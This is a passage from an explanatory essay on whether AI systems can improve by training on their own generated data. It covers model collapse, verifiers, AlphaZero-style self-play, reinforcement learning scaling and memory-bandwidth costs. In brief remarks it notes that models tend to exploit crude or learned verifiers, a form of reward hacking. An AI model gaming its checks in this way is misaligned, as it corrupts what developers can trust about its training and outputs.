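There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the first batch contains no "hail". In that case the second model gives "hail" a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. If "hail" comes up twice, its probability doubles. Nothing corrects the share back towards 1 per cent, so chance errors accumulate until only one word is left. That word is most likely "rain", but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is "hail".

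At the start, two reports picked at random differ 18 per cent of the time. On average, this figure shrinks by a hundredth of its value each generation, to 6.7 per cent after 100 generations and 0.1 per cent after 500. With batches of N reports, the fraction lost each generation is 1/N, so larger batches slow the decline but don't stop it.

This is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made widely known with a 2023 preprint and a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained successive generations of several kinds of model, including language models, and found that the rare parts of the original data disappeared first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments as using the same number of samples in every generation, always drawn from the previous model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes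 the decline mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. This fits the data processing inequality. The report about the coin carries only 0.32 bits after a second messenger with the same error rate passes it on.

### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if developers add each generation's output to the old data instead of replacing that data. The expected error can be calculated exactly for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table gives each generation's expected error as a multiple of the first model's.

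| Generation | Newest output only, same amount each time | Newest output only, growing amount | Real data and all earlier output kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the last column, generation i makes up a fraction 1/i of the data when it joins. Because the error is squared, noise from generation i is weighted by 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

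Experiments with language models mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the "real" data came from machines. When each generation's output replaced the old data, the models got steadily worse, and by the eighth generation one was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the output was added to the old data instead, their loss stayed level or fell. The error of an image model trained on photographs of faces still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses.

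Avoiding collapse still falls far short of improving, however. No figure in the last column of the table is below 1, so no later model beat the first, which was trained on real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports similar work in which so much generated data accumulated that the final model was worse than one trained only on real data.

### Does self-training need an outside anchor?

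Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that a system that becomes fully autonomous will degenerate. He describes the training data at generation t as a mixture

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where P is the true distribution, Qₜ is the current model's output and αₜ is the share of training signal from outside. If α stays above some fixed positive level, an ideal model converges on the truth. At α = 0.1, for instance, only 12 per cent of its original error is left after 20 generations. If α falls towards zero, variety disappears as it does in the weather example. The model's averages also wander at random, because each generation adds some sampling error and nothing corrects it. Zenil thinks that forecasts of runaway self-improvement assume exactly this, since they imagine systems that need less and less from outside.

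But a vanishing share of outside data isn't enough to cause collapse. When data accumulates, as in the regression above, real data makes up 1 per cent of the total by the hundredth generation, but the error is only 1.63 times the original. Zenil's random-walk argument assumes that every generation adds about the same amount of noise, but each generation adds less noise when the dataset grows. His mixture also leaves out the output of earlier models, which accumulation keeps.

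Zenil's α is also much broader than exogenous data as defined here. It includes simulator results and any output that an outside verifier has approved. If a system writes all its own proofs and learns only from those that a checker accepts, α never falls. Zenil accepts that his theorems don't cover such systems, or AlphaZero. He replies that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended work in language or the physical world, that a learned verifier can degenerate, and that a model will exploit a crude fixed one. His argument therefore concerns verdicts from outside the system and does little to challenge claim (a), that most useful training data will be self-made.

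An early version of the paper described generative models as unable to produce truly novel concepts. In the revised version, Zenil disclaims that view and accepts that more computation can lead to better explanations of the same observations. He tests this on 48 binary sequences, each produced by one of 11,250 simple mechanisms. From the first 16 bits, a small neural network predicted the next 64 with 54 per cent accuracy, barely above chance. Methods that searched through candidate mechanisms reached between 64 and 75 per cent, but they had a large advantage because the true mechanism was among the candidates.

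In a second test, three systems started with 8 bits of evidence and added more over 14 rounds. The first added its own predictions and finished with 54 per cent accuracy. The second received a true bit at a randomly chosen position each round and reached 99 per cent, and the third chose which position to ask about and reached 100 per cent. All three stayed consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency did not indicate accuracy. Zenil calls the source of the true bits a verifier, but it supplies content, so the test mostly shows the value of data from outside the system. Singling out one of 11,250 equally likely mechanisms takes about 13.5 bits, and the first system received only the initial 8.

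### What a verifier changes

A verifier is most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A laptop can check the factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to find them on an ordinary computer in a human lifetime. Mathematical proofs are similar. If there are 20 possible moves at each of ten steps, there are about 10¹³ possible sequences to search, but a checker has to go through only the ten steps of the sequence it is given.

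A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts can make thousands of attempts, keep the proofs that a checker accepts and learn from them. The checker directs the model's computation towards consequences of the axioms that are worth storing. It adds no information about the outside world, because the axioms already determined whether the theorem was true. A laboratory test does add such information, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the system to the information it had before the test.

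Since factoring is harder than multiplying, developers can also multiply two primes and ask the model for the factors. Based on their theory, Finzi and colleagues similarly advise making synthetic data with functions that have no simple, fast inverse. If the output is too hard to predict, though, models may learn nothing from it, as happened with Rule 30.

Filtering can't restore lost variety, because a filter can only select from what the model still produces. For example, if a weather model no longer generates hail, a filter can't bring it back, however good the filter is.

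Mistakes by the verifier matter most on hard problems, where fewer of the model's answers are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If a tenth of the model's answers are correct, 69 per cent of those that pass are correct. If only a hundredth are correct, the figure drops to 17 per cent, and the model trains mostly on wrong answers.

Without an independent check, a model can judge its answers only by its own standard. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post comparing language models with DeepMind's Go programs, claims that fine-tuning a model on its own output stops helping after two or three rounds. The commenter suggests that by then the model has been producing only "better" answers and can no longer distinguish which are better. The commenter gives no measurements, but the explanation is consistent with Zenil's first system,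 which could not learn from agreeing with itself.

### Could human games alone have produced AlphaZero?

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, started from networks trained to predict moves from expert human games. *Planning in LLMs* points out that language models have the same kind of objective when they predict the next token. In another forum discussion, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Vladimir Nesov disagreed about how capable a system could become through such imitation alone.

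Gietelink Oldenziel said he would be surprised if training a model repeatedly on human games from before 2014 gave it AlphaZero's ability. He expected it to imitate human play and perhaps slightly surpass the best human. The human games went up to about 2,800 points on the rating scale he used, and AlphaZero was above 3,200.

Nesov suspected that the real obstacle was a shortage of games. He expected that a model trained on many more human games at the same level of play would need only a little compute for further tuning to become superhuman. He argued that a model can learn what all the players know, which is more than any single player knows.

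This is partly right. If 60 of 100 players would find the best move in a position and the other 40 would make different mistakes, a model that always picks the most common move plays better there than the average player. The murder-mystery argument also suggests that predicting strong players could require more understanding than any one of them has. But picking the most common move doesn't help when hardly any human would consider the best one. Nobody can test Nesov's version, because it would need more human games than exist. It would also depend even more on exogenous data, whereas AlphaZero generated its games by playing against itself.

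Nesov suggested that synthetic text could be useful even if it is worth less per token than real text. For example, it might take more than 50 trillion synthetic tokens to match a model trained on 50 trillion tokens of real text, but training on 500 trillion synthetic tokens might still produce a better model than ten passes over the real text.

Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes over 50 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 390 trillion fresh tokens. To match that with the same compute, synthetic text would have to be worth roughly 78 per cent as much per token as fresh human text. If the comparison is with 40 passes, the threshold falls to roughly 37 per cent, because later passes add so little. Low-value synthetic data therefore becomes worthwhile only for developers with a lot of compute, and Nesov doubted that there would be enough compute for general intelligence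 unless synthetic data also became better per token.

Gietelink Oldenziel objected that cavemen had no internet to learn from, yet humanity went on to create it. Nesov replied that this took on the order of 100,000 years, possibly because people first had to discover general thinking skills and pass them on through language. Language models can learn those skills from existing text, so he thought they could make a lot of progress by applying them to new problems without inventing more. This history is weak evidence either way about learning from self-made data, because people were in constant contact with the world throughout.

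## How far has self-generated data taken AI systems, and did compute set the pace?

Language models can't yet learn from random parameters, as AlphaZero did, because they would almost never write a correct answer for a verifier to reward. Developers first train them on human text and add self-generated data later, in amounts and at costs that vary widely. In this section, "memory" means accelerator memory and storage capacity. It matters because longer rollouts and larger models need more of it and can improve the performance that reinforcement learning reaches.

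### Board games

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead along many continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. This usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the result of the lookahead, and its estimate closer to the outcome of the game. The improved network makes the next lookahead better, and the cycle repeats.

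In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a program from random parameters, giving it only the rules. They used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to learn from them. Playing took far more chips because the program runs its network on many positions to choose one move, but needs to process that move's position only once to learn from it. The two kinds of chip differ in speed, so the 78-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide to how the compute was split.

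After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion program. In a 100-game match after training finished, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it found each of the twelve most popular human openings without having seen a human game.

Generating more data here required practically nothing but chip time, so compute set the pace. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how regularly performance improves with compute by training AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points to a program's Elo rating, enough to win about 95 per cent of games against the weaker version. The gains stopped only when play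 was close to perfect. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

Later work has found similar patterns. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes agents trained with between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations and rated by playing them against one another. In one test, the fitted curve overestimated the best network size by 31 per cent, but an agent of the predicted size performed nearly as well as the best agent.

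### Proofs and worked solutions

DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker. To supply it with theorems, a language model translated about a million human-written problems into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs of these statements and learned from those the checker accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they reached the silver-medal standard. Human contestants get nine hours in total, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem. It spent part of that time making up variants of the problem and training on its proofs of them.

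DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, used neither lookahead nor a formal language. It wrote out its reasoning in ordinary text, and simple programs checked the final answer or ran the code. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge the answers, because the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The model wrote all the reasoning it learned from, but the problems and their answers came from outside.

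DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its larger models had written. Several of the smaller models became much better at mathematics without any reinforcement learning of their own.

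### A model that sets its own problems

DeepSeek still needed a supply of problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write these as well. The same model acts as proposer and solver, and Python, the programming language, serves as the verifier. One round works like this, with an invented task:

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and a request for something different. It writes a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds up the squares, and suggests [1, 2, 2, 3] as the input.
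2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, gives two different results or uses a forbidden library, the system discards it. Here it returns 14 both times, so 14 becomes the correct answer.
3. The model now sees only the program and the input, and tries to work out the result. Suppose it makes eight attempts and gets two right.
4. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1. A wrong but readable answer gets −0.5, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, here 0.75, but it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails.
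5. Training adjusts the same parameters for both roles, and the task joins the store of examples for later rounds.

In a second type of task, the solver gets the program and its result and must find an input that produces that result. In a third, it gets some inputs and their results and must write the program, which Python then tests on examples the solver wasn't given.

Zhao and colleagues' formula rewards the proposer most for the hardest tasks that the solver still occasionally gets right, so a task solved once in eight attempts earns more than one solved four times. However, they describe tasks of moderate difficulty as the most rewarding.

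The loop started with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. The table compares the resulting model with others from the same family, all with about 7 billion parameters. The scores are average percentages on three programming tests and six mathematics tests.

| Model | Human-supplied problems for reinforcement learning | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model before Absolute Zero | None | 56.6 | 23.9 |
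| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| Trained on programming problems | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 |
| Trained on mathematics problems | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| Trained on mathematics and programming problems | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Developer's own general-purpose assistant | Not stated | 56.3 | 37.0 |

The model gained 15 points in mathematics even though it practised only on programs, but part of that gain may be what any competent further training would have brought out. The assistant in the last row scored nearly as well in mathematics, and when Zhao and colleagues applied their method to the ordinary base model instead of the coding model, the overall average was almost level with the assistant's. The two models that trained on the most human mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics.

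"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from trillions of tokens, mostly human text and code, and this earlier training seems to matter a lot. Absolute Zero raised the overall average by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. One of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points.

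It is also unclear how long such a loop keeps working. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loop differs from self-play in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so an improving player automatically faces a stronger opponent. A proposer and a solver have no such relationship, and Liu and colleagues compare them to a student who also writes the curriculum. They used Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity measure to estimate how much structure a model could learn from its self-made data. For the same three types of task, the amount varied substantially from round to round.

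They think three things are missing. A better solver should also make the proposer and verifier better, which happens only partly in present systems. The model's capacity should grow from round to round, through a larger network or more time to think, because otherwise the new tasks become noise it can't learn from. And the system should still take in outside information, with the model choosing what to look for. Increasing the model's capacity would add to the demand for memory as well as compute.

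### Software

Software offers richer problems than short puzzles, and running a program's tests is a fairly objective way to check a solution. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta had a model put bugs into existing software projects and then learn to repair them. The model needed no human descriptions of the bugs, but people had written the projects. Its score rose by about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports, and by about 8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

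Yang describes a related experiment in which a language model proposed changes to the code that trains other models, and a second component implemented and ran them. Each round tested 128 or 256 ideas, and the model combined the best earlier ideas or tried new ones. On a mathematical reasoning task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent of the best human entry. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, it cut the time from 36.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes. The model generated the ideas itself, but testing each one required a real training run, so the resource needed for this outside check was mostly compute.

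### Synthetic text for pretraining

Puzzles and tests cover only a small part of what a general system should know. To teach a model the contents of 265 specialised books, Yang and colleagues had a language model list the people, things and ideas in each book, then use facts from the book to write passages about how they were related. They did this because simply rephrasing the books gave too little variety. After training on the passages, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 56.2 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the books without consulting them, up from 39.5 per cent. The original model scored 60.4 per cent when it could consult the books, so training on the synthetic text gave about four-fifths of the improvement that access to the books did.

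A second method by Yang and colleagues uses no outside teacher. They paired documents on similar subjects within a fixed collection and trained a model to write one document when shown the other. This model then wrote many new documents, and they trained a fresh model on both the real and synthetic text. Compared with repeating the same collection for equal training compute, this achieved about 40 per cent of the improvement that unlimited real text would have brought. The comparison does not count the compute used to write the synthetic documents.

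In one of Yang's examples, a real web page about coffee in San Diego described one café's staff as average. The synthetic article based on it called them amazing and added a count of the city's coffee shops that doesn't appear in the excerpt shown from the real page. Such text can teach a model what articles about coffee are usually like, but it is a poor source of facts about San Diego.

Synthetic pretraining text also isn't necessary for a strong model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that first trained on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text. Its developers used no text generated by language models at that stage and tried to remove AI-written pages from what they had collected. The model then trained on a further 3.55 trillion tokens, with more weight on science, mathematics and code. It began to learn from its own reasoning only after this, through reinforcement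 learning, and had seen no examples of such reasoning before.

### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They trained models on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through them repeatedly, and tested them on 1,000 similar problems they had set aside. The results followed the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

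Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 2. It reaches 40 per cent at C_mid, 52 per cent with twice as much compute, 57.6 per cent with four times as much and 59.6 per cent with ten times as much. One per cent more compute adds 0.2 percentage points at C_mid, but less than 0.01 at ten times C_mid. Compute can therefore be the binding constraint early in a run and hardly matter later.

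The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 GPUs running for about four days. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run and accurately predicted the second half. So the fit works for at least a doubling of compute, which is useful for planning but is little evidence of how a hundredfold increase would turn out.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one way of training, and changing these can raise it:

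- **A larger model.** A model with 17 billion active parameters, and more in total, overtook the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model after only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Its pretraining had of course cost more.
- **Longer rollouts.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but lifted the ceiling.
- **More problems in each training step.** Small batches looked better at first, and larger ones overtook them.
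- **More exact arithmetic.** The chips that wrote the rollouts and the chips that learned from them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using higher precision in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

The last item shows that a ceiling doesn't necessarily reflect the limit of what a model can learn, since this one came largely from rounding errors. In Khatri and colleagues' final training method, which combined several improvements, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models and longer rollouts both need more accelerator memory, so a laboratory short of memory could reach a lower ceiling even with plenty of spare compute.

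The supply of problems can also limit progress. The model learns nothing from a problem if all sixteen of its attempts succeed or all sixteen fail, because training then has no better attempts to favour over worse ones. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. A model that keeps improving will eventually exhaust any fixed set of problems and need harder ones from people or from a proposer.

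Several studies in 2026 looked for better ways to use a fixed amount of compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with compute and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues had found almost no effect when they varied the number between 8 and 32, though they suspected that an effect might appear with larger batches. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute used to score the rollouts, which matters when the verifier is a large model.

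Other reports describe steady gains without a visible ceiling. Meta found that its Muse Spark model improved by about the same amount each time it multiplied the number of training steps by a given factor, though it measured this on the training problems. Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps. These results can still be consistent with a ceiling, because the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and a curve with a ceiling to two training runs, then continued each run to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming bent towards a ceiling.

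If each tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain, progress depends on how fast developers can multiply their compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar rise between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Increases this large are easy while reinforcement learning uses a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining, so a 27-fold increase would make the two equal. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can't grow much faster than the developer's whole compute budget.

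In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a training budget between pretraining and post-training. They used chess because they could control everything the model learned. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations, and finally learned by reinforcement from puzzles with known solutions. With a small budget, devoting nearly all of it to human games worked best. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for a 20-million-parameter model.

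This trend favours claim (a), that most useful training data will be self-made. But models first trained on more human games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and each doubling of the games increased the rate of improvement by roughly the same amount. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. More outside data therefore made the self-made data more productive, which suggests that one doesn't simply replace the other.

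### New abilities or old ones brought out?

Even large gains may come from abilities that a model had already acquired from human text. Yang Yue and colleagues argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models often matched or beat them when both had many attempts.

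A test with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model solves the first problem in 50 per cent of its attempts and the second in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 95 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, however, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only the first.

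*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues' view for short training runs. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers properly, although longer training also modestly improved the model's reasoning. The problems were easy, and a model that makes 64 attempts can sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

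*What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. Its evidence is one training run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, as a year's AIME does, the model solved only one fewer problem.

Models are likely to have difficulty learning from problems at the edge of their ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from. Even a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one correct attempt in only 1.6 per cent of groups of sixteen. A curriculum of gradually harder problems can help, because practice on the easier ones can raise the chance of a first success on the harder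 ones.

Training for longer may also help. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported solution strategies that they hadn't found in the original model. The gains tended to be largest where the original model did worst.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects within the same models, and pass@1 alone was not enough to predict which one would occur. On mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 usually fell. But on BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

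They also compared the strategies in the two models' answers to 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, against 3.24 for the original model. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's sixteen answers to the same question. On one programming question, all sixteen original answers compared pairs of positions directly, while eleven of the trained model's answers used a faster search. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in sixteen answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that merely changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

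In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could see the probability the model gave to every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it strengthened some correct moves that had started with almost no probability, but it also strengthened wrong ones. This helps explain why success with one attempt improved steadily while success with sixteen attempts hardly changed in the larger models.

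Whether training adds a new ability or brings out an old one is partly a question of how often the model succeeded before training. A network that plays random legal moves has some tiny chance of playing a perfect game of chess, but nobody would say that it already had AlphaZero's skill. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, a critic can say that the model could already solve it, but a user who can make 100 attempts is now much more likely to get a solution. How much of an "old" ability a developer can bring out then depends on how much compute it can use to find rare successes and reinforce them. Yue and colleagues' finding still matters in practice, since most training runs so far seem to have worked mainly with abilities the model gained in pretraining.

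### Mathematics and software in late 2026

Competition mathematics has become too easy to distinguish the best models. In June 2026, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME and 94.5 per cent on the 2026 AIME. It scored 87.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of self-contained programming problems, but only 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, which requires changes to real software projects. Microsoft AI considered it competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, and leading developers have since released stronger systems, including GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the two programming scores may partly reflect the verifiers, since a software project's tests capture only some of what its owners want, whereas a contest problem fully specifies what counts as correct.

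Self-made data doesn't account for all of these results. MAI-Thinking-1's scores also depend on 30 trillion tokens of human text, human preferences, outside tools and checks written for particular tasks. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Astra's whole run, so pretraining compute alone doesn't explain strong results in checkable fields either. Microsoft AI disclosed more than most leading developers, which don't publish how many rollouts they generated, where the problems came from or how much of the pretraining text was synthetic. Without this information, outsiders can't separate the contribution of self-made data from that of better human data, larger models and more compute.

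## Does generating data strain memory more than arithmetic?

Unlike a model trained only on human text, a model that makes its own training data has to generate text as well as process it, and generating text puts a very different load on the hardware. In this section, "memory" means both accelerator memory capacity, which limits how many texts a group of chips can generate at once, and memory bandwidth, which limits how fast they can generate them.

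### Why writing is slower than reading

When a model reads a text, every token is already there, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens. This happens in pretraining, when a model takes in a prompt, and when it learns from a finished rollout. When a model writes, it can't start on the 500th token until it has chosen the 499th, so it has to fetch all its parameters again for each token. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decoding.

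Reading and writing text differ in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte fetched. If a model performs two operations per token for each two-byte parameter, reading a 10,000-token text involves about 10,000 operations per byte of parameters, while writing a single text involves one. Nvidia's H800 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations and fetch roughly 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully used.

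### A worked example

Suppose a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, has 100 billion 16-bit parameters, which take up 200 gigabytes. Eight of the chips just described, with 80 gigabytes each, can hold the model with 440 gigabytes to spare. They can do the arithmetic for one token in 0.025 milliseconds, but fetching the parameters from memory takes 7.5 milliseconds, about 300 times as long. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the chips would have to write about 300 texts at once, using each parameter they fetch for one token in every text.

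Each rollout also needs its own KV cache. At 0.33 megabytes per token, a rollout of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes, so only 13 fit beside the parameters. Caches start small and grow, so about twice as many might fit if the rollouts started at different times. With 13 rollouts near full length, the chips fetch 629 gigabytes to write 13 tokens, one for each rollout. This takes 23 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 0.3, so the arithmetic units are busy 1.4 per cent of the time. Comparing each new token with all the earlier ones takes more arithmetic, which could roughly double that percentage at this length.

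Extra memory capacity alone wouldn't solve the problem. All the rollouts share the parameters, but each cache is useful only to its own rollout. However many rollouts are under way, each new token requires fetching its rollout's entire cache. For a full 33-gigabyte cache, that takes 1.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for the token takes only 0.025 milliseconds. In this example, fetching the cache takes longer than the arithmetic once a rollout passes about 2,000 tokens.

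Nvidia's newer Rubin chips each have 288 gigabytes of memory and fetch about 20 terabytes a second, according to Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX. He gave the figures in a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in MatX. Pope said that arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth had grown roughly in step over several generations of chips, so a dense model still needs a batch of about 300 texts.

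A smaller cache has a larger effect. In the same lecture, Pope estimated from published prices that a leading model might need only about 2 kilobytes per token, less than a hundredth of the figure above. The table applies these figures to the example, along with a less extreme 20 kilobytes per token. It leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens and the time chips spend exchanging data.

| Eight chips and cache per token | 100,000-token rollouts that fit | Arithmetic units busy | Tokens per second |
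|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips, 0.33 megabytes | 13 | 1.4% | 550 |
| Rubin chips, 0.33 megabytes | 63 | About 2% | 4,400 |
| Older chips, 20 kilobytes | 220 | 23% | 9,200 |
| Older chips, 2 kilobytes | 2,200 | Up to 100% | Up to 40,000 |

Rubin chips would generate data eight times as fast, but their arithmetic units would be idle for nearly as much of the time. Shrinking the cache to 2 kilobytes makes arithmetic the limit, because a batch of about 425 rollouts then keeps the units busy and fits easily in memory. Whether memory or arithmetic is the limit therefore depends heavily on the cache size, which the leading developers don't usually publish.

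### What bandwidth does to costs and context lengths

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, made a similar calculation in a forum post about a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters running on 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The arithmetic for one token would take 0.05 milliseconds, while fetching the parameters from memory would take 27 milliseconds. A single user would therefore keep the arithmetic units busy about 0.2 per cent of the time, and 100 simultaneous users might raise this to 20 per cent. Erdil concluded that running AI models has massive economies of scale, since someone running a large model alone might pay a thousand times as much as a big provider charges. If each user spends ten minutes a day on the service, a provider needs 144,000 users to have 1,000 online at any moment.

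A laboratory that generates training data doesn't have to wait for customers and can start as many rollouts as its memory holds, so Erdil's reason for favouring providers with many users matters less. But he also assumed that the working data for each text is usually much smaller than the model, and that isn't always true of long rollouts. In the example above, 13 caches take up more than twice as much memory as the parameters.

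Pope argued that bandwidth also limits how much text a model can use at once. He recalled that context lengths rose from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 around the time of GPT-4, then stayed near that level for a year or two. The arithmetic per token grows only slowly as the context gets longer, but in ordinary designs the cache to fetch grows in proportion to the context length. He concluded that much longer contexts would cost too much, and told Patel, "I actually don't see a very good path to solving that."

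Adding hardware only partly relieves the strain on memory. If a developer splits a model over four racks of chips, each rack holds a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of each rollout's cache. But keeping all four racks busy takes four times as many rollouts, so each rack holds as much cache as before.

Pope and Patel also looked for evidence in price lists. They assumed that output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens. If prices follow costs, reading memory takes about five times as long as arithmetic when a model generates text. Google's Gemini 3.1 costs 50 per cent more for contexts above 200,000 tokens. Pope inferred from this that fetching the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic at about that length. With an assumed 100 billion active parameters, this gives the figure of 2 kilobytes of cache per token.

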